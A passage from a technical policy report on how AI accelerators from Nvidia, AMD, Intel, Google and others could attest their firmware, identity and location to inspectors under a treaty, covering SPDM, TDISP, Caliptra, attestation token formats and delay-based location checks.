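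However, the host's account can show which software was using the chip, which the chip's signature cannot. For a register of chips, or a check on their firmware, the chip's own signed message is better because it doesn't depend on the processor maker. Verifying a claim about what a chip computed would probably require both, with the processor's report covering the software that recorded the computation.

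On the five-step scale, getting the chip's original message out of a TDISP host probably requires a profile that makes the signature, the full transcript and the caller's nonce mandatory. Developers also have to finish the Linux interface, which is ordinary software work. If a TSM doesn't request or keep the signature, its maker would also have to supply new firmware, and the inspected state's operators would have to install it because an inspector can't update a TSM from abroad.

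## Accelerators from other makers

A host processor can collect an SPDM report only from an accelerator that answers SPDM requests. Nvidia's recent chips do, but a treaty would also have to cover chips from AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon and Chinese companies such as Huawei and Cambricon.

The table shows what the makers have documented. "No public evidence" means that the maker's documents discussed below describe the chip but do not mention the feature. A "no" would require a statement that the chip lacks the feature, and none of the documents contains one. "Not checked" means that the comparison does not cover the maker's security documents, so those rows are not evidence either way.

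| Accelerator | Date of evidence | SPDM | TDISP | Other attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct MI350X and MI355X | 2025 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| AMD Instinct MI350P | May 2026 | No public evidence | No public evidence | Yes, based on DICE |
| AMD Instinct MI455X | July 2026 (launch) | Yes | Probable; AMD names only "Trusted I/O" | Not needed |
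| Intel Gaudi 2 | September 2022 | No public evidence | No public evidence | Yes, Intel's own format |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google TPU, Trillium and later | November 2025 | No public evidence | No public evidence | Yes, internal to Google |
| Google TPU 8tx | 2026, not yet on sale | No public evidence | No public evidence | "Confidential inference", method not named |
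| Amazon Trainium | – | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Huawei Ascend | – | Not checked | Not checked | Research design only (2024) |
| Cambricon | – | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### AMD

AMD's white paper on CDNA 5, the architecture of the MI455X, describes an on-chip root of trust that supports SPDM. It does not give the SPDM version, the list of measurements or the certificate issuer, so an inspector could not tell from the paper what the chip's SPDM responses would contain.

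AMD's MI455X probably supports TDISP, though this is an inference from AMD's wording. AMD writes that the GPU has a trusted execution environment with "Trusted I/O". On its processors, AMD uses the same phrase for SEV-TIO, which is built around TDISP, a protocol that AMD helped to develop.

There is less evidence for the previous generation. AMD's white paper on the MI350X and MI355X covers their PCI Express link and the ways to divide a chip among virtual machines, but not attestation. AMD (2026) lists secure boot and "Platform-Level DICE Identity and Attestation" for the MI350P, a plug-in card from the same family. SPDM is a common way to deliver the firmware-dependent certificates that DICE produces, so the card may well support SPDM too. Buyers have a reason to want SPDM support, since the Open Compute Project, through which data-centre operators share hardware designs, names SPDM as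 the attestation standard in its specification for managing plug-in accelerators.

AMD has published more detail for a more modest product, the MA35D video card. *SPDM Attestation*, from Xilinx, which AMD bought in 2022, describes a controller on the card that reports 15 measurement indices. A request for index 15 returns a string of raw device identifiers, formatted for Microsoft's Cerberus security design. SPDM's type code can mark an entry as raw data, but an inspector's software would still need Xilinx's document to know that this entry holds identifiers.

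### Intel and Google

Intel's Gaudi 2 can sign a report on how it booted, but not in SPDM's format. The patch *habanalabs/gaudi2* (Liberman, 2022) added this feature to the Linux driver. A program passes a nonce to the chip, and the firmware returns the boot measurements, a signed summary of them, the public key and a certificate. The field names come from the trusted platform module (TPM), the standard security chip in personal computers. An earlier version of the patch had TPM in its title, and Greg KH (2022), a Linux maintainer, asked why it didn't use the kernel's normal TPM interface.

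The Gaudi 2 nonce is only 32 bits long, against SPDM's 256, so an operator could record signed replies and replay them after loading forbidden firmware. If the chip can sign ten reports a second, a year of recording would collect about 315 million of the 4.3 billion possible replies, giving the operator a 7% chance of having the reply to any one nonce. Inspectors who knew about the weakness could work around it by sending three nonces in a row, since the chance of the operator having all three replies would be about 0.04%.

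Gaudi 2 may be close to supporting SPDM. The chip already has a key, a certificate and boot measurements, and a later patch, *accel/habanalabs/gaudi2*, lets programs request signed information about the device as well. That suggests the firmware can sign more than one kind of message. Intel could perhaps add an SPDM responder as new firmware, the third of the five steps, if the signing key works with SPDM's format and the chip has room for the code. Nothing suggests that Intel plans to. Intel's verification service has instructions for attesting Nvidia's GPUs, and it forwards their reports to Nvidia for checking.

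Google designs its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) for its own data centres and rents them out from there. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes Google's attestation for a service that handles personal data for its AI products. Each machine's report relies on Titan, Google's security chip, and covers the software from the first replaceable code up to the operating system. Google compares the report with reference values that it keeps internally, and gives the machine a secret key only if they match. Users' devices connect only to servers that can prove they hold the key.

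That protects a user who trusts Google to compare the report with the reference values, but it is nearly useless to an inspector at present, because she sees neither. Google had an outside auditor review the design, publishes hashes of the programs it runs, and plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence. Google doesn't describe any report signed by the TPU. If only Titan signs, the evidence covers the server and its software, and the software would report the number and type of TPUs attached.

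Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists an upcoming model, the TPU 8tx, for "secure and confidential inference" but does not name a protocol. Google already uses other makers' chips for a customer that wants outside verification. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe the platform Google built for Apple's private cloud service, which runs on Intel processors and Nvidia Blackwell GPUs with Titan underneath. They do not explain the choice of chips, and Apple may have had reasons other than verification.

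### Two designs that do not trust the host

TDISP needs a trusted component on the host processor. Researchers working with Graphcore's and Huawei's chips have tried to do without one. An inspector would then still have to rely on the accelerator's maker, but not on Intel, AMD or Arm as well.

Graphcore, a British company, makes AI chips that it calls Intelligence Processing Units. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes extensions that create a trusted execution environment inside one. A hardware root of trust attests to the device and controls the start of each protected job. The model and data owners encrypt their material beforehand and release the keys only after checking the attestation. Encryption engines on the chip then decrypt code and data as they arrive, at the full speed of the PCI Express link, so the host handles only encrypted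 material. This lets several owners train a model together without a confidential virtual machine.

Graphcore built experimental support for confidential computing into its GC200 chip, and the researchers tested it on a development board. The protection slowed training by less than 5%. Training was still up to 17 times faster than on CPUs protected by AMD's confidential virtual machines. The paper doesn't describe a product that customers could buy with the feature switched on.

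*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar idea for Huawei's Ascend chips. The user sends the encrypted model, data and compiled operations to the chip. The host's software delegates a region of the chip's memory to the protected job and loses access to it, so it can't read the decrypted contents. The chip also performs task attestation, which checks that the operations it is about to run belong to the model the user supplied. The researchers tested an implementation with the Llama 2 and Llama 3 language models and found little slowdown, with no changes to the AI software.

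Task attestation is the more interesting part for a treaty because it concerns the work a chip does, the hardest of the five treaty claims, while SPDM identifies the firmware the chip loaded. An inspector still couldn't use it directly, because the result goes to the user, who in an inspection is the state under suspicion. A treaty version would have to give the result to someone else without revealing the model. Ascend-CC is a research implementation, and the paper doesn't show that Huawei sells chips with it.

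### Caliptra

If each maker builds its own root of trust, an inspector has to judge each one separately. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is an attempt to share one design. It is open source, so a company can copy it into its own chips, and anyone can read the circuit descriptions and firmware.

Caliptra measures its own firmware in stages. Its read-only code hashes the first replaceable code before running it, and that code hashes Caliptra's main firmware. The rest of the chip sends Caliptra measurements of its own firmware to record. Each stage also produces a new key, so the keys depend on what the chip has loaded. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, Broadcom, Google and Nvidia, explains how the keys build on one another.

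| Key | What goes into it | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial identity | A secret fused in at the factory | Nothing |
| Local identity | The same secret, plus random values that the owner can add to the fuses | The owner adding new values |
| First firmware key | All of the above, plus a hash of the first replaceable code and the owner's configuration | A change to either |
| Runtime key | All of the above, plus a hash of the main firmware | Any update of that firmware |

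The draft recommends the local identity to data-centre operators who issue their own certificates, because it protects them if someone copied the factory secret before delivery. Under a treaty, however, the owner is the suspect and can give the chip a new local identity by adding new values to the fuses. A register of chips should therefore use the initial identity, even though someone could have copied the secret behind it at the factory.

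Because the keys depend on the firmware, a treaty body could certify a chip's first firmware key, and every later report under that certificate would imply that the code was still the approved version. The certificate stops working when the code changes, but it works again if the operator restores the old code, so a body that wanted to ban an old version would also need a revocation list.

Caliptra's core produces signatures, but separate firmware on the same chip handles SPDM messages. When that firmware receives a GET_MEASUREMENTS request, it gathers the recorded values and gets the signature from Caliptra. OpenPRoT's *Attestation* documents open-source firmware of this general kind, which can run on various hardware roots of trust and requires SPDM 1.3 or later. This firmware can also act as a requester, collecting reports from the accelerators and network cards in a server and checking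 them without an outside connection. Plug-ins translate reports in makers' own formats. An inspector might find such firmware useful, but she would have to trust the chip it runs on.

The draft also fixes a gap that would matter to any outside body that wants to certify chips. SPDM 1.3 has a command, GET_CSR, that asks a device for a certificate request. But the device signs the request only with the key to be certified, so the request doesn't prove which device sent it. An operator could generate a key on a laptop and submit a request signed with that key. The draft defines an extra command for which the device's reply includes a fresh nonce and is signed with a key that already has a certificate. The command uses SPDM's vendor-defined messages, so the standard doesn't need to change, though the chip needs new firmware. Several parts of the draft are still blank, including the one on confidential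 computing.

None of the manufacturers' documents used for the table names Caliptra as part of a chip on sale. AMD says the MI455X supports SPDM but doesn't identify the underlying design. There is therefore no public evidence of Caliptra in a shipping AI accelerator, though such a chip may exist.

Even wide adoption would meet only part of a treaty's needs. Baker and colleagues want vetted open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, which leading AI chips would then have to adopt. They list comparing a scan of the finished chip with the published design as a separate unsolved problem. Two governments could read Caliptra's source and still not know whether a particular chip contains it unaltered.

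### When the accelerator isn't on PCI Express

TDISP's test for accepting a packet relies on PCI Express features, the T bit and the IDE stream, which a chip on another kind of link doesn't have.

AMD's MI455X, for example, connects to the processor over the company's own Infinity Fabric at up to 256 gigabytes per second. The server review site ServeTheHome says this is the first time AMD has connected a separate Instinct accelerator to a separate processor this way. It describes the link as effectively PCI Express 6 with cache coherency, which means the two chips keep a consistent view of shared data. Because of that resemblance, AMD could adapt TDISP's steps fairly easily. The lock, the report and the four states could stay as they are, with Infinity Fabric's own encryption replacing IDE. But AMD would define the replacement, and an inspector couldn't tell from the public standard whether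 it gave the same protection.

SPDM carries over to other makers' accelerators more easily than TDISP because it isn't tied to PCI Express. A chip on a proprietary link can still use SPDM to prove its identity and sign its measurements, but the inspector loses the standard evidence of which virtual machine the chip was serving.

Links between accelerators fall outside TDISP's main path too. Up to 72 MI455X chips can share memory over an Ethernet-based fabric, which can encrypt traffic with the AES-256-GCM cipher. The operator can split the fabric to isolate groups of chips. A signed record of those groups would help an inspector determine how many chips worked together, but AMD doesn't describe one. On Nvidia's Hopper, by comparison, attestation covers the switches that join eight GPUs.

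Some accelerators have no external link. AMD's MI300A puts processor and GPU cores in one package, and many phone and laptop chips include an AI unit. *SoC peripheral TDISP* (Hartley, 2024), a Qualcomm engineer's presentation to Linux developers, considers how to adapt TDISP to devices on the processor's own chip. The device is wired in at the factory, so the operator can't swap it for a fake or tap the link. Hartley therefore makes both SPDM and IDE optional and relies on isolation inside the chip. The locking step is still needed and may even be harder, because on-chip devices have extra routes to memory, interrupts on dedicated wires, and dependencies shared with other parts of the chip.

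That is a sensible simplification for a customer. But an inspector wants SPDM as much for the signed report as for the authentication, and without SPDM the evidence about the accelerator has to come from the processor's own attestation. Hartley also asks Linux to allow interfaces, reports and measurements that differ by architecture and by chip, which would make a common format for a treaty harder to reach. Hartley's slides are a proposal from September 2024, and Linux's shared TDISP layer still did not support such devices in mid-2026.

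### How much computing power has documented support

The share of the world's AI computing capacity in chips with documented support would be

share = Σ (*Nᵢ* × *Pᵢ* × *sᵢ*) / Σ (*Nᵢ* × *Pᵢ*)

where *Nᵢ* is the number of chips of model *i* in service, *Pᵢ* is the speed of one chip, and *sᵢ* is 1 if its maker documents support and 0 otherwise. Makers publish *P*. The documents above give a partial list of *s*, with Trainium, Ascend, Cambricon and Gaudi 3 still to be filled in. None of them gives *N*.

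Guessing *N* could distort the estimate. AMD rates the MI455X at 40.3 quadrillion operations per second in a 4-bit number format, about four times the MI355X. If AMD's customers had four MI355Xs for each MI455X, the MI455X would make up a fifth of the chips and about half of the capacity in that format. In formats where it is at most twice as fast, it would make up no more than a third of the capacity. An estimate therefore needs an agreed number format as well as sales figures.

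The missing counts would have to include chips that never reach the open market. Google advertises single training clusters of up to a million TPUs, so leaving TPUs out could distort the result badly. The counts would also have to exclude retired chips and, for a treaty, separate the chips by country. Data on actual use is missing too. Even if a chip supports SPDM, its operator can run firmware without it or a host that never requests attestation, and only the operators know how often that happens.

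## Common formats for reports from different vendors

Suppose that Acme, an imaginary company, sells an accelerator called the A1. Its management firmware is version 4.2.0 and has security version number 7, a counter that makers raise when they fix a security flaw. Debug access is off. An inspector asks the chip for its measurements over SPDM, and one block of the signed reply consists of these twelve bytes:

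`02 01 08 00 86 05 00 34 2E 32 2E 30`

The bytes decode as block 2, in DMTF's format, with eight more bytes that give the type (a raw firmware version), the length (five characters), and the text "4.2.0". The block is valid SPDM, but it doesn't identify which firmware has this version, because DMTF lets each maker decide what block 2 means.

Cloud companies that run equipment from many makers have the same problem, and standards bodies have defined several formats to deal with it. The formats cover the measurement labels, the signed message that contains the measurements, and the list of expected values.

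### Labelling the measurements

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG DICE Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM* (2024) defines a manifest that supplies the labels. Acme's firmware would describe the component (vendor Acme, model A1, and an identifier for the management firmware) and attach its values (version "4.2.0", security version 7, and a hash). These records are called concise evidence.

The manifest goes at index 0xFD. SPDM 1.3 uses the structured manifest type, but SPDM 1.2 can carry the same contents as a freeform manifest. A chip connected to a host with Intel's 2023 design, which uses only version 1.2, could therefore still send the manifest.

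The manifest begins with a table of contents that lists one or more pieces of evidence. It can also hold links to reference values and a profile identifier. This gets around SPDM's apparent limit of one manifest per device, because a treaty's record could be a separate entry in the list, and Acme wouldn't have to merge it with its own record.

To save space, Acme's manifest could point to block 2 instead of repeating "4.2.0". Another component, such as the host's firmware, would then look up the value and write it into the evidence. The Trusted Computing Group notes that this component's authentication may replace the chip's. In an inspection, the component would probably belong to the operator, so a treaty should require the chip to write the values directly in its manifest.

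Byte order can also cause errors. SPDM stores the security version number lowest byte first, while the manifest stores it highest byte first. Software that didn't reverse the bytes would read version 7 as 7 × 2⁵⁶, or about 500 quadrillion. Policies normally set a minimum version, so any firmware with a number above zero would then pass, however old.

### A signed token

The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* defines a signed message, or token, that carries this evidence and that processors, hard drives and accelerators can all produce. The token's four mandatory fields are the verifier's nonce (8 to 64 bytes), the debug status, a number that identifies the profile, and the measurements as concise evidence. The A1's token would contain "4.2.0" in the measurements field.

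The chip signs the token with ECDSA P-384 and attaches the certificate for the signing key. An inspector can check the token without the log of SPDM messages, and the chip can send it over a protocol other than SPDM. The second signature and the certificate make the reply considerably longer than the 358 bytes estimated earlier for a bare treaty manifest.

The debug status field is already ambiguous, though it looks like the simplest one. RFC 9711, the IETF's general standard for these tokens, has five values, including 1 for "disabled" and 2 for "disabled since boot". The profile's worked example uses 2 but labels it "disabled". The profile also gives no rule for converting SPDM's device-mode bits into one of the five values, so Acme's engineers would have to choose. A chip whose debug access is off now but was on two years ago could truthfully report 1 or, if it has restarted since, 2.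 Neither value would reveal the earlier debugging, which SPDM's history bit does record, so a treaty would need the original bits as well.

The profile has a similar mistake in its grammar, the machine-readable definition from which programmers build their software. The text describes the issuer's name and the token's serial number as optional, but the grammar omits the question mark that makes a field optional. A strict program built from the grammar would reject a token that lacks either field, even though the text allows it.

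Version 1.0 also permits only one signature algorithm, so a Chinese chip that signs with SM2 couldn't comply. The Open Compute Project plans to create a new profile, with its own identifier, when it adds post-quantum signatures, and it could add SM2 the same way.

### Reports that a virtual machine collects

When a confidential virtual machine uses a device, the device's evidence goes to the virtual machine first. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes a token for passing that evidence to outside verifiers. The token has a profile identifier, a nonce and one section per device, which holds SPDM measurements, certificates or both. The TDISP interface report and SPDM's opening messages are optional.

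The optional signature block could help an inspector a good deal. It contains both nonces, the full log that the chip signed, and the chip's own signature. With the certificates, that is enough to check the signature, which the processor makers' designs don't clearly preserve.

The software that builds the token may itself check the device and pass on its own conclusions, and Poirier and colleagues concede that the receiver can't always tell whether it has received those conclusions or the device's evidence. The format also allows entries for older devices that can't attest and are identified only by unsigned vendor and model codes. A treaty's verifier should reject those entries and require the signature block.

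The June 2026 version also accepts only measurement blocks 1 to 239. That range includes the A1's version string at block 2, but not SPDM's manifest at block 253 or device mode at block 254. Those two could appear only as raw bytes inside the signed log, where ordinary software wouldn't look for them. The limit should be easy to change while the text is still a draft.

The Poirier group issued version 9 of the text on 28 May and version 10 in June. In August, Smith (2026), in *Call for adoption*, asked the IETF's attestation working group whether to adopt it, and the working group did so in September under a new name. Version 10 was intended for informational status, which would not make it an IETF standard.

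### Publishing the expected values

The inspector still needs to know whether version 4.2.0 is acceptable. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines CoRIM, a file format for reference values. A CoRIM file has an identifier and can have a profile, a validity period and the names of the organisations behind it. It mainly lists components and their expected values, described in the same way as in concise evidence so that software can match the two.

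For the A1, Acme might publish a minimum security version of 7, a set *H* of approved hashes, and the expected device-mode bits *r*. A mask *k* selects the bits that matter. If the chip reports security version *v*, hash *h* and bits *d*, the verifier's policy is

accept = (*v* ≥ 7) and (*h* is in *H*) and (*d* AND *k* = *r* AND *k*)

For example, two bits cover invasive debugging. The left bit is 1 if the chip can report whether this debugging is active, and the right bit is 1 if it is active. The expected value is 10 and the mask is 11. An A1 with debugging off reports 10 and passes. A chip with debugging on reports 11, and a chip that can't report its debugging state returns 00, so both fail.

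CoRIM also lets several organisations sign the same file, so an American and a Chinese inspectorate could both endorse Acme's list. The verifier keeps track of which party vouched for each value, so a policy could require endorsements from both governments as well as from Acme. One organisation can also sign the file with two algorithms, which SPDM doesn't allow for a chip's report.

| Format | Writers' employers | Status in late 2026 | Known implementations |
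|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Computing Group's evidence binding | Arm, Broadcom, Dell, Fraunhofer SIT, Intel, Microsoft | Published, January 2024 | OpenPRoT's firmware design |
| Open Compute Project's token | Not listed by name | Version 1.0 | OpenPRoT's firmware design |
| IETF token for assigned devices | Linaro, Fraunhofer SIT | Working-group draft | Veraison's collecting program works in the way the draft describes |
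| CoRIM | Fraunhofer SIT, Nvidia, Arm, Huawei, one independent | Draft 12, in the working group's last call | Veraison; OpenPRoT's firmware design |

The open-source project Veraison builds verification software. OpenPRoT uses the Open Compute Project's token as its main format and fetches CoRIM files to check the token. None of the four specifications names a commercially available AI accelerator that uses the format.

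The formats fit together partly because Birkholz and Fossati worked on three of the four. CoRIM is the closest to becoming an IETF standard. *Early Review of draft-ietf-rats-corim-09* (Fioccola, 2026) raised only minor concerns about an earlier draft.

### One service for Intel and Nvidia

A company that rents a protected machine with an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs would normally need attestation from two services. Intel's Trust Authority combines them. According to Intel (2026), the customer's software collects the processor's signed report and reports from up to eight GPUs, and sends them to Intel. Intel checks the processor's report itself and forwards the GPU reports to Nvidia, which returns a signed token with its verdict. Intel then checks the certificate on that token and includes the token in its own.

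The customer receives one token, but it relies on checks by two verifiers, Intel and Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no token. Intel can also run Nvidia's checking software itself, but it still gets the reference files and revocation status from Nvidia.

Intel's sample token for Blackwell chips lists the debug status as "disabled" and the VBIOS version as 97.00.D9.00.35. The debug field has the same name as in the Open Compute Project's token because both follow the IETF's standard. For the measurements, the sample gives "success" instead of the hashes, so an inspector would learn that Nvidia approved the chip but couldn't compare the measurements with her own list.

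Intel lets a customer write one policy for the whole token, with rules for each kind of hardware or for combinations. A rule that forbids debugging on either chip still has to name two fields, because Intel's processors have their own true-or-false value for this.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, proposes a standard format for the combined result. The format separates what the hardware reported from what the verifier concluded, and it has an optional field for the complete original evidence. An inspector could use both features. But the draft covers only Microsoft's Azure cloud and assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, which rules out most large training runs. It is also an individual submission that no IETF group had adopted by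 May 2026.

### A treaty profile

The following sketch is inferred from the formats and is not a published proposal. It takes the Open Compute Project's token and makes several optional fields mandatory.

| Mandatory field | Where it goes | Meaning under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Token and SPDM request | The same 32 random bytes from the inspectorate in both places |
| Device identifier | Token | A permanent number that the treaty's register links to the chip's identity certificate |
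| Maker and model | Token | The names on the treaty's list of covered chips |
| Debug status | Token | The current state, using the IETF's five values |
| Device mode | Measurements | SPDM's original bits, including the debug history |
| Firmware list | Measurements | Name, version, security version and hash of all code that can use the signing key or change a field in this table |
| Boot count | Token | Number of starts since manufacture, which the operator can't reduce |
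| Uptime | Token | Seconds since the last start |
| Protected time | Treaty record | Seconds since the last start that the chip has spent in confidential mode |
| Treaty edition | Treaty record | The exact version of these definitions |

TDISP keeps no history of when a device left its protected state. Protected time would partly fill this gap, because the inspector could compare it with the device's uptime.

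The last two fields need a separate place in the token because its profile field must contain the Open Compute Project's identifier. If a treaty replaced that identifier, ordinary verification software might reject the token. But the project's profile allows makers five private fields of about 100 bytes each, and the treaty record could go in one of them. A registered CBOR tag at the start of the record would let software find it in any of the five, even if Acme already used some. Any remaining private fields could later hold more data, such as a count of the computation performed.

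Anyone can register a CBOR tag numbered 32,768 or higher, so DMTF or a national standards institute could register one before a treaty secretariat exists. Who controls the tag's definition matters more than who registers it. CoRIM sensibly requires a new identifier for any change to a profile, however small. The same rule would prevent either government from quietly changing what a field means.

Freshness needs more than a nonce. An operator running forbidden firmware could receive the inspector's request, restart the chip with approved firmware and then answer. Let the inspector send request *i* at time *sᵢ* and receive the answer at *tᵢ*, with boot count *bᵢ* and uptime *uᵢ*. She accepts the second of two reports as fresh if

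(the nonce matches) and (*t₂* − *s₂* ≤ 10 minutes) and (*b₂* ≥ *b₁*)

If the boot count hasn't changed, the uptime should also have grown by about as much as her own clock:

*u₂* − *u₁* ≈ *t₂* − *t₁*

Suppose a chip reports a boot count of 41 and an uptime of 86,400 seconds at noon on Monday. At noon on Tuesday, a boot count of 41 and an uptime of 172,800 seconds would mean that it ran without a restart. A boot count of 42 and an uptime of 300 seconds would mean that it restarted five minutes before it answered. One restart proves little, since chips crash, but a chip that restarts after every request should be inspected in person. This check works only if the operator can't lower the boot count. The Open Compute Project treats the boot count as audit information that a verifier usually can't confirm.

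The makers would have different amounts of work to do.

| Maker | Likely firmware changes |
|---|---|
| Nvidia (Hopper and Blackwell) | Labels for the 64 measurements, the device-mode bits, the counters, and reports outside confidential mode |
| AMD (MI455X) | Unclear until AMD publishes what its SPDM reports contain |
| Intel (Gaudi 2) | The token, and a nonce of 32 bytes in place of today's 4; the existing driver could deliver the token without SPDM |
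| Google (TPU) | Tokens from the Titan security chip that outsiders can check, and evidence about the attached TPUs |
| Huawei and Cambricon | Unknown; possibly a version of the token signed with SM2 |

On the five-step scale, the profile needs new firmware but no new protocol. Any chip without a protected place to store a boot count would need new silicon, or at least a new part on the board.

### Whether this is a new standard

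One objection is that the profile amounts to a new standard. The makers would still have to agree on what each field means, which is harder than agreeing on message formats. The history of CoRIM supports this. The Trusted Computing Group cited a 2023 draft of CoRIM in its own specification, and in November 2026 CoRIM was still a draft, 162 pages long, even though most of its contributors work for companies that want such a format. Treaty negotiators would include people who suspect each other of cheating, so they may take longer to agree.

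Supporters can reply that the profile would need no new chips, because it would use the signing keys already in the hardware and makers could deliver it as an update. Mistakes in a definition are also cheaper to fix than mistakes in a chip.

The reply is convincing about cost but less so about time. Simple fields, such as a nonce (a random number) or an uptime (a count of seconds), should be quick to settle. The firmware list is much harder, because only Acme knows which code can change a treaty field. If Acme left one program off the list, that program could falsify the boot count while every remaining hash still matched. Protected time is hard for a different reason. Nvidia's confidential mode and Huawei's research design protect different things in different ways, but a single number would treat an hour in one as equal to an hour in the other. Engineers would have to compare the designs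 before diplomats could agree on the field.

Chip makers could start on this before any treaty exists, since their cloud customers want most of the same fields. As a trial, two or three makers could report the same ten fields from chips already on sale, and an outside group could write one program that reads all the reports. The special cases that program needed would be a fair measure of how much the makers still had to agree on.

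## Checking where a chip is

A treaty profile can carry a chip's firmware versions and boot count, but it can't prove where the chip is. Location is still a useful test case, since the US Congress and Nvidia have both looked for ways to verify it on chips already in use. The motive is export control, because smugglers buy restricted AI chips in one country and resell them in China.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly sent real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. The replicas had no attestation keys, so one challenge would have exposed them. But the real chips could have answered a challenge over the internet from China as correctly as from the declared building.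 To distinguish between those locations, a verifier also has to time the answer.

### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had privately shown customers software that estimates which country a chip is running in. According to TechInformed's summary of the report, the software infers location from the time a machine takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, and it works as an optional layer on top of confidential computing. PC Gamer adds that Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell, which has stronger attestation features, and was considering extending it to older chips.

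Nvidia's own announcement that month was vaguer. Nvidia described an opt-in service that customers install, which collects data on power use, memory bandwidth, connections, configuration and errors, and sends the data to an Nvidia portal. Nvidia also said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

The product is now on general release as Fleet Intelligence, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. Daily or on demand, an open-source program on the host collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to Nvidia, whose Remote Attestation Service checks them and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia groups machines by the physical or cloud location in which the customer enrolled them, and its description of the product doesn't mention measuring delay to check that location. The released version therefore seems to verify the chip's identity and firmware but rely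 on the customer to report its location.

Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips but attests only Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, so a treaty could not rely on it to attest the H800 and H20, Hopper chips that Nvidia made for China. Its daily checks may mean that Blackwell can sign reports outside confidential mode, though Nvidia does not specify the mode.

### The Chip Security Act

An operator with something to hide can decline an opt-in service. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some means of detecting diverted chips. The stated purpose of an official draft from that July, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), is to make the department issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg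 Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main clauses of the committee's version. Within a year of enactment, the department must require exported chips to have a mechanism that shows, as far as practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic on-site audits would count. The department could therefore comply with this version without a signed report from any chip. Avellar and Grunewald quote a stricter wording, which calls for "mechanisms that implement location verification", so what the department must require will depend on the final text.

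*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes another clause, under which the act does not require kill switches or geofencing. Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

The bill was not yet law on 3 December 2026. Its supporters are trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office, reported that the chip bill would go into a package of amendments to the Senate's version. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures, according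 to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Export enforcers do not yet use delay to check a chip's location under any other rule. Avellar and Grunewald class the method as "novel", their label for methods that nobody yet uses to verify export controls.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips. This is one supporter's recollection, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond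 to requests for comment. A rough prototype that already works on Nvidia's H100 is better evidence. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the prototype's reference servers were ordinary capacity rented from Google Cloud.

### From delay to distance

The method needs a landmark, a trusted server whose location the verifier knows. The landmark sends the chip a challenge and measures the time *t* until the reply arrives. The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

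*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

where *v* is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. Each millisecond of round trip therefore allows at most 150 km in a vacuum, or 100 km through fibre. A reply that takes 30 ms puts the chip within 4,500 km by the first figure and 3,000 km by the second.

An inspector should use the vacuum figure, because the fibre figure assumes that the operator has no faster link. A state could build a chain of radio relay towers, and radio signals travel through air at nearly the vacuum speed.

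An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one proves nothing about its location. A treaty should therefore require evidence that a chip is at its declared site, not that it is absent from a forbidden one. Suppose the declared site is in Singapore, beside a landmark. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory, is roughly 2,000 km away, so a reply within 13 ms rules out mainland China but not Malaysia, which is just across a strait.

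Many location services instead estimate a machine's most likely position. O'Gara and colleagues describe methods that do this using past delays to each landmark. These methods can be more precise when the operator is honest, but a dishonest operator can make the machine seem nearer to a landmark or farther from it than it is. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could delay replies by routing them the long way round, or speed them up with dark fibre, which is spare cable that carries no public traffic. Dark fibre defeats an estimate based on typical internet speeds, but not a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

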